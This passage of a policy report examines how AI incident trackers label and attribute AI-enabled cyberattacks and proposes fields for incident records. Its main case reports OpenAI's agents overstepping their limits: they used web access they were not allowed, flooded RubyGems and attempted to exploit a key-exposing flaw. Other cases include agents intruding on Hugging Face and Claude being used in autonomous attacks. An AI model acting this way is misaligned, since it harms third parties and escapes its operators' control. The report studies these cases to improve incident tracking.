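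The OECD's monitor is even less consistent about what a single entry covers. OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes* (2026) is about CrowdStrike's annual report, which found an 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks. OECD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Target Autonomous AI Agents and Enterprises* (2025) and OECD's *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Surge as Adversaries Exploit and Target AI Systems* (2026) are about two other CrowdStrike reports. Each of these entries covers many attackers. By contrast, OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) is about one person. According to the entry's explanation, the autonomous attacks failed and the hacker stole data by conventional, manual methods, neither of which the title indicates.

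### What "confirmed" confirms

By 17 November 2026, Miessler's tracker, *AI Hacking Incidents*, contained 289 attacks since January 2023. It grades the evidence that attackers used AI.

| Grade | What it requires | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The model provider, victim, a government or the main investigator states that AI was used, and has evidence such as provider records or recovered prompts | 146 |
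| Strong | A credible security company or agency infers AI use from traces such as comments in code | 110 |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim | 33 |

These grades are more informative than labeling every case "alleged", although the top two can be hard to tell apart. In the JADEPUFFER case, Sysdig was the main investigator and had plenty of forensic detail, which fits "confirmed", but it inferred the agent's involvement from comments and speed, which fits "strong".

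The grade also does not indicate who was responsible. The tracker's entry for Storm-2139 is "confirmed" because there is good evidence that people misused Microsoft's image generator. The grade does not mean that Storm-2139 was a single organization.

An attack can also be labeled "confirmed" without a second investigator having checked it. Only 57 of the 289 attacks have two or more independent publishers, while 201 have one and 31 are known only through an incident database. Even if all 57 are among the 146 confirmed attacks, the other 89 lack a second independent publisher. Many of these confirmations may still be correct, since a model provider is sometimes the only party with the relevant records.

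The yearly totals rose from 27 in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. The site includes a warning that these are counts of published reports. If there were 1,000 attacks in both 2025 and 2026, and companies published 8% of them in the first year and 17.7% in the second, the totals would still be 80 and 177. Attacks have probably increased, given how much better AI agents have become, but the totals cannot show by how much.

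The share of attacks in which AI did some of the attack work itself rose from 16% to 45% between 2025 and 2026. A general increase in publishing would not explain the rise, because it would affect other attacks too. But security companies may be keener to write about an autonomous agent than about another AI-written phishing email, which would raise the share.

On a companion site, Miessler counts 26 "attacker groups" that have used publicly available agent tools. The total depends on unsettled questions about which groups are the same. For example, if it counts Storm-0940 and VAPOR PANDA separately and they turn out to be one group, it will fall by one.

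### From a company's blog to a statistic

Editors of the AI Incident Database have applied Sysdig's term "agentic threat actor" well beyond Sysdig's own cases. They have used it for an intrusion at Thailand's finance ministry by an attacker whom the researchers could not identify, and for a data breach in Spain where the regulator has named neither the attacker nor the AI system. The vendor's term now has its own page and list of incidents, which a researcher could easily cite as evidence that such actors are spreading.

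The label can then reach MIT's tracker, which processes the AI Incident Database's reports, and Miessler's, which relies on an incident database alone for 31 attacks. Someone who finds the same attack in all three might think three organizations confirmed it, when the evidence may come from one blog post. As with the hotel Wi-Fi attributions, repeating the evidence does not strengthen it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of responsibility after AI harms, notes that the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC, draw mainly on news and trade media. Those outlets often work from company announcements. Incident 1201's two sources were Anthropic's report and a news story about it.

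People who repeat an attribution tend to leave out the doubts about it, as happened with Anthropic's attribution of GTG-1002. The entry in the OECD's monitor, *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), states the attribution as fact. Machine-written notes beneath two of the news articles explain why the case counts as an AI incident. They discuss the break-ins and the use of Claude but not the evidence for Chinese involvement. The OECD discloses that it doesn't verify the articles, but readers will give a title under the OECD's name more weight than the newspaper stories behind it.

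CrowdStrike's annual reports could even create some of the evidence that appears to confirm them. When CrowdStrike reports a surge in attacks and newspapers cover the report, the monitor gains an entry. An analyst who later plots the monitor's entries will see a rise that comes partly from CrowdStrike's own announcements.

*Tracking Incidents of Hacking Using AI Tools* (Schneier, 2026) recommends Miessler's tracker in a single sentence, without mentioning the grades or the warning about published reports. This does little harm while people follow the link, but readers could easily miss the warning if someone quoted only the total.

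### How well coders agree

An older version of MIT's tracker listed 51% of incidents as "intentionally caused". Such figures come from a language model that reads each incident's reports and labels whether a human, an AI or something else was responsible, and whether the harm was intended. The Hugging Face intrusion is hard to label this way because OpenAI did not intend it, but its agents knowingly carried it out.

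Researchers usually test coding by having two people code the same incidents independently. Simple agreement can be misleading, because coders who guess will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. If two coders each call 51% of incidents intentional, they will agree about half the time by chance. If they agree on 80% of incidents, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

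For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts coded ten incidents. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more, was 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the level of risk under EU law. Several language models did at least as well as the experts on severity and on questions of cause, but matching a score of 0.31 does not show that a model judges severity well. With revised instructions, one model matched the experts on all five sets of categories. The researchers developed those instructions on the same ten incidents, so they plan to test them on new ones. They did not test whether coders agree on who belongs in the developer and deployer fields.

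Other studies also found that language models compare well with people, partly because people disagree so much. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.56 between humans and 0.69 between the model and humans for injuries involving self-driving vehicles. For chatbot incidents, the averages were 0.68 and 0.81. The samples were small, and the paper treats the result only as a sanity check. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which examined how people code the responses to AI incidents, two annotators overlapped less with each other (0.66) than either did with a language model (0.76 and 0.81). Perhaps the model's choices were closer to an average of human judgments than either annotator's were.

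Coders seem to agree more on how an incident harmed the victim than on why it happened. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two people independently coded 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable for the type of harm but only moderate for the way the AI system had failed, so the researchers treat all their findings about failures as provisional. Database fields about responsibility may be unreliable for the same reason, since assigning responsibility usually depends on knowing what went wrong.

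Relying on one expert does not solve the problem. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a study of a well-known list of security risks, used a single reviewer to decide the correct labels for 1,200 incidents. The labels the reviewer chose before seeing the language models' consensus differed from it 75% of the time, but the final labels differed in only 553 cases. If the 75% applies to all 1,200 incidents, the reviewer switched to the models' answer in at least 347 cases. The reviewer may have been correcting mistakes or deferring to the models.

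Better agreement between coders would make the statistics more consistent, but coders can only work with the reports they have. Two careful coders who read the May articles about GemStuffer would probably both have wrongly concluded that a human attacker had acted deliberately, giving a kappa of 1.

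## What an incident record should contain

Those coders would have done better with a form that let them record what the packages did and answer "unknown" for everything else. Several organizations have designed forms for reporting AI incidents, and lawmakers have begun to require reports from some companies. These forms differ greatly in how much a reporter has to write about who was responsible.

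### What existing designs require

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out the OECD's design for incident reports in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They collected 88 possible criteria from two incident databases, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a portal for product recalls, then reduced them to 29. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material, the severity, the type of harm, details of the person reporting, and how the AI system was related to the incident. Developers and deployers share one optional field, so if only one company is listed there, readers cannot tell whether it built or deployed the system.

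Reporters classify the AI system's relation to the incident by choosing from a list that includes "direct cause", "human error" and "overreliance and intentional misuse". None of the options fits GemStuffer well. Perset and colleagues describe a direct cause as a malfunction or a wrong output, but OpenAI's agents were working on the tasks OpenAI had set, using a method nobody had approved. The closest match is operator error, which covers inadequate monitoring but not what the agents did.

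In *AI Incidents*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Dixon and Frase (2025) propose that mandatory reports include details of the provider, the operator and the deployer, which is an improvement on a single field for all three. They also want technical causes recorded separately from causes such as weak governance and misuse, partly to distinguish intentional from unintentional harm. That division does not work well, because their technical causes include data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data), which is usually deliberate, and their other causes include weak governance, which usually isn't.

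The American state laws require much less. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the California statute and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), both provide for reports with the same four contents:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a "critical safety incident"
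- a short, plain description
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models)

Only the last of these is directly relevant to responsibility. Developers must report an incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, counted from when they discover it or have good reason to believe it happened. OpenAI has not disclosed when that was for GemStuffer.

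GemStuffer probably falls outside the California law. According to National Law Review's summary, the law's definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers to subvert safety controls. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The RubyGems flood fell far below that threshold, and nobody has published evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI.

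Even if OpenAI had filed a report, RubyGems might never have seen it. Both states exempt these reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymized, aggregated information about them each year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

The EU comes closer to requiring an explanation. By law, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Under a voluntary code of practice, they report the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause, among other things (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights or property (ALLAI,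 *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025).

A separate EU duty covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in sensitive decisions about people. The European Commission gave August 2026 as its starting date when it published draft guidance. A&O Shearman notes that the guidance does not deal with general-purpose models.

### How STIX separates an attack from its author

Security teams share threat intelligence in a data format called STIX, which has separate entries for an attack and whoever was behind it. OASIS Open, the standards body responsible for STIX, illustrates this with an invented country, Franistan, that interferes in an election in Branistan.

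| Type of entry | What it describes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | Attacks on particular targets over a period | Operation Bran Flakes, which put false information on a party's website |
| Intrusion set | A larger body of related activity | APT BPP, which also includes a second campaign |
| Threat actor | Whoever is behind the activity | Fake BPP |
| Identity | A real person or organization, or a class of them | Franistan Intelligence |

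Links labeled "attributed-to" connect the entries. The full specification (OASIS Open, 2025) lets each link have its own author, date and confidence level. If analysts learn that Franistan was not involved, they can withdraw one link and keep the rest.

The format cannot stop people from treating a presumed group as a real one. The specification's sample of a "grouping", a type of entry suited to unfinished investigations, is titled "The Black Vine Cyberespionage Group". Readers may also never see the distinction. MITRE's *The ATT&CK Specification* shows that what its catalogue calls a "Group" is an intrusion set in the underlying data, so the claim about the Winnti Group is weaker in the data than on the web page.

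STIX also assumes an intent to attack, since a campaign consists of "malicious activities" and usually has an objective. A draft extension, OASIS Open's *Incident Extension Suite* (2024), is better suited to AI agents because its events need neither an attacker nor a goal, and analysts can record that a tool performed them. They should also mark an incident "suspected" until they have researched it well.

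However, the draft's standard links attribute an incident only to an intrusion set or a threat actor. An analyst who used them to attribute GemStuffer to OpenAI would have to list the company as a threat actor, which repeats the problem with the Diamond Model's adversary corner. STIX allows custom links, so an "operated-by" link would solve this.

### The fields, and what they cost

An incident record needs about eight fields to cover the cases in the earlier sections. Some of the information is easy to collect, but some could hurt people if published in a database.

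| Field | Who could supply it | Main cost of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| What was observed | Victims and investigators | May expose victims, or a flaw that nobody has fixed |
| Model, agent software and versions | The model provider, or whoever recovers the agent's logs | Shows attackers which tools work |
| Operator | The model provider, the police or the operator | A false accusation, harassment or a lawsuit |
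| Developer | Public documentation | Associates programmers with strangers' crimes |
| Degree of human direction | Whoever holds the operator's instructions | Exposes private conversations and gives plaintiffs evidence |
| Grouping and its reason | The analyst who made the group | Shows attackers which habits to change |
| Attributions | Whoever made each claim | May reveal confidential sources |
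| History of changes | The database's editors | Keeps disproved accusations in view |

The observation should not depend on a theory about who wrote the code or why. "Code in the packages copied council web pages" is true whoever wrote the code, while "attackers stole council data" includes a guess about motive and wrongly implies that the data was private.

An incident record should list the model and the agent software separately because people combine them freely. ARTEX can run on DeepSeek or Claude, and MJ Rathbun's operator claimed to have switched models several times. Dixon and Frase would also require model cards, which describe a model's training and intended use. These would help regulators compare products, but a model card applies to every copy of a model, so it cannot show what instructions one operator gave.

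The operator field needs more options than a name or "unknown". Anthropic may know who owns an account without publishing the name, and Rathbun's apparent operator came forward anonymously. Adding the options "known to the provider" and "came forward anonymously" would help researchers find the evidence without exposing anyone. For free software, the product's name is usually enough in the developer field.

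Human direction is harder to record. The OECD framework has an optional four-level autonomy scale, from a system that only supports a person to one with no human in the loop. JADEPUFFER's agent, MJ Rathbun and the agents that attacked Hugging Face could all get the highest rating. Yet someone probably chose JADEPUFFER's victim, it is not publicly known whether a person ordered Rathbun's attack, and no one at OpenAI seems to have chosen Hugging Face as a target.

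An incident record should include whether a person chose the goal, chose the target, and approved the harmful step. These three facts would distinguish the GTG-1002 case from the Hugging Face intrusion. In the GTG-1002 case, people did all three, even though Claude did most of the work. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI chose the goal of the test but apparently did not choose the target or approve the harmful step.

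The answers could be expensive for a company, because a report of what staff had seen and when could become evidence in a lawsuit like the one over Hugging Face. According to act legal, the Commission makes clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure companies a little, but a plaintiff could still use the facts in the report. Regulators will probably get fuller answers if they keep this field confidential at first, though outsiders then cannot check it. An independent investigation agency, which Dixon and Frase recommend, could examine the evidence and publish its conclusions.

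A grouping needs a rule for membership as well as a name. "Packages whose code copied web pages into new gems" is a rule others can apply and dispute. The analyst should also state the grouping's purpose, as Caltagirone and colleagues advise.

Each attribution should be a separate entry with the claim in its original words, its author, the date, the evidence and the author's stated confidence. Editors can add their own confidence but should not replace the author's. They also need to note when two authors relied on the same evidence, as Microsoft and Anthropic may have done in the hotel Wi-Fi case. The OECD framework already requires reporters to state their connection with the incident. The same disclosure would be useful for every attribution, because Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in how people see their own cases.

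STIX is a good model for recording changes. Only the creator of an entry may revise it, and every revision has a new timestamp, so a researcher can cite the version they used. Someone who disagrees has to make a new entry, which they can link to the original. But the standard lets each user decide whether to keep old versions, and in one of its examples the recipient deletes a withdrawn entry and keeps only some of the details. An incident database should keep old versions, except that if it has wrongly named a private person, it should remove the name and record only that it withdrew an attribution.

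Of the eight fields, only the observation, its source and the date need to be mandatory, plus a reason for grouping events if the record covers several. Filling in all eight may be a lot for a small team of editors, and Dixon and Frase warn that complicated forms discourage reporting. The OECD framework makes the date optional, which is a strange choice for a system meant to reveal trends.

Defenders should not have to wait for a complete incident record. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes a formal report to a government body from the continuous exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. A list of malicious packages belongs in that exchange on the first day, even if the record's operator field is still blank.

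### Three policies on names

A database could adopt the labels that outside companies use. The best reason to do so is that readers search for them. Someone who has heard of GemStuffer can find Socket's technical evidence through that name, and a new name would only create another alias. Editors also have no telemetry, so they can't easily correct Microsoft or CrowdStrike. But editors who adopt these labels also adopt each company's mistakes and marketing, as happened with Sysdig's term "agentic threat actors".

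A neutral number implies nothing about a gang, a country or a motive, so it remains correct when the theory changes. It also gives hackers nothing to boast about. Google abandoned its numbered actor labels because people could not remember them, but that matters less in a database, which people can search. The numbers must still be linked to the names people use, or nobody will find the records.

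The most cautious policy is to record no actor until the evidence passes a threshold. The strongest reason for it is that false accusations, which stolen accounts make likely, are very hard to retract. Copies of the May reports on GemStuffer are still circulating, and an innocent person accused in similar reports could suffer for years.

This policy also discards a lot of correct information. Suppose outside companies name an actor in 300 of a database's incidents, and 240 of the names are right. A strict threshold might admit only 100 names, 95 right and 5 wrong. It would keep out 55 wrong names but also 145 right ones. By Porter's reasoning about crime links, the threshold is worthwhile only if including a wrong name does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as leaving out a right one (145 ÷ 55).

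That condition probably holds for a private person's name, but it is less clear whether it holds for a label like VAPOR PANDA. A threshold can also benefit companies that stay silent. The statistics would include OpenAI because it confirmed its role in GemStuffer, but might omit a company that said nothing about a similar incident.

An incident record should identify the incident by a neutral number and list outside labels as search terms, each with the name of whoever coined it. The operator field should name a company only after the company admits its role, a court finds it responsible, or two parties with separately collected evidence agree. The database should name a private person only after a conviction or that person's own public admission, and until then it should keep the name out of the attributions too.

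Under these rules, the record would attribute the claim about GTG-1002 to Anthropic, include Anthropic's stated confidence, and list the operator as "unidentified". Many records would have almost nothing in the operator field. That would frustrate researchers who want to count attackers by country, but it would accurately reflect how little the public evidence establishes.

### GemStuffer in May and in September

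The table shows how the GemStuffer record could have looked on the day Socket named the campaign, and then after the September attribution and OpenAI's confirmation. The number is invented.

| Field | 13 May 2026 | After 11 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number and search terms | 2026-0417; "GemStuffer" (Socket) | No change |
| What was observed | New accounts flooded RubyGems with packages. RubyGems stopped registrations and removed more than 500 packages. Some packages copied public pages from three London councils. | The May text stays. Added: the first package dates from 5 May, over 2,000 followed on 11 and 12 May, and more appeared in late May and June. Agents tried at least six times to exploit a flaw that could expose users' keys, with no evidence of success. |
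| Model, agent software and versions | Unknown, including whether AI was involved | OpenAI's agents; model and version not published |
| Operator | Unknown | OpenAI, by its own statement, for an unstated number of packages |
| Developer | Unknown | OpenAI |
| Human direction | Goal, target and approval all unknown | OpenAI set the tasks. There is no sign that a person chose RubyGems or approved its use. |
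| Grouping and its reason | Socket's 155 packages and versions, grouped by what their code did. They appear to overlap with the wider flood. | Socket's group stays. Added: a larger group based on package names, requested files and a shared web retrieval service. |
| Attributions | No named actor. Socket infers an experienced Ruby programmer from habits in the code. Editors' confidence: low. | Socket's inference stays, marked "superseded". Added: Kitts and colleagues attribute the packages to OpenAI's agents; OpenAI confirms that its agents used RubyGems; RubyGems cannot establish the author from its own evidence. Editors' confidence: high that OpenAI's agents took part, moderate that they published every package. |
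| History | Created 13 May | Each addition dated, with its source |

Editors have to mark only one statement in the May entry as superseded, the inference about the programmer. The number, the observations and Socket's group are still correct. An entry for a threat actor called GemStuffer would have needed much more correction. OASIS Open advises making a new entry when a change substantively alters the old one's meaning, such as moving a threat actor to another country. Replacing a supposed gang with a company's malfunctioning test would surely qualify, and editors would then have to check every link to the old entry.

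The September entry adds attempts to obtain keys. These fit what Dixon and Frase call a near miss, in which harm nearly happened but chance or a safeguard prevented it. A database that recorded only completed harm would leave out these attempts.

The maintainers of an AI incident database probably would not have created the May entry at the time. The published accounts described a human attacker or a script, so there would have been no good answer to the OECD framework's mandatory question about the AI system's role. Databases cannot accept every flood of spam in case an AI agent turns out to be behind it. It is more practical to create the record once someone finds evidence of AI, then reconstruct the earlier version from dated reports and label it as a reconstruction. Researchers could then see how long the agents went unrecognized.

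### The same form for a crowd

The sexualized images that X users made with Grok are a different test of the form, because the model's provider was obvious from the start and there was no single author. The observation field would give the estimate of three million images, along with its method and limits. The model field would list Grok, the developer field would list xAI, and the grouping field would cover all the images made with the new editing feature.

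The operator field needs the option "many operators, no known connection" for cases like the Grok images. Recording the operator as "Unknown" would suggest an attacker not yet identified, and someone counting unsolved attacks would then put the images in the same category as the GemStuffer incident in May. Recording "Grok users" would treat a crowd as a single actor, like the "Chatbot users" listed beside the weapons cell in Yemen.

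The field for human direction is easier to fill in, since a person usually chose the subject and asked for the image. But this answer could make xAI look blameless, because the form has no place for its decision to release the feature without adequate protection. Dixon and Frase include a field for the safeguards that existed before an incident, and the Grok record should have one too. It would contain the fact that users could alter strangers' photos with a short public reply, and the dates in January when X restricted the feature.

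Investigators may want to track the few users who made many requests. Each of these users could have a separate record, linked to the main one with the label "used the same feature" and closed to the public if it would identify a victim. The link would not imply that the users had spoken to each other.

The safeguards field would also improve the GemStuffer entry. OpenAI says its agents were not supposed to have web access, so the field would record that this restriction existed and failed.
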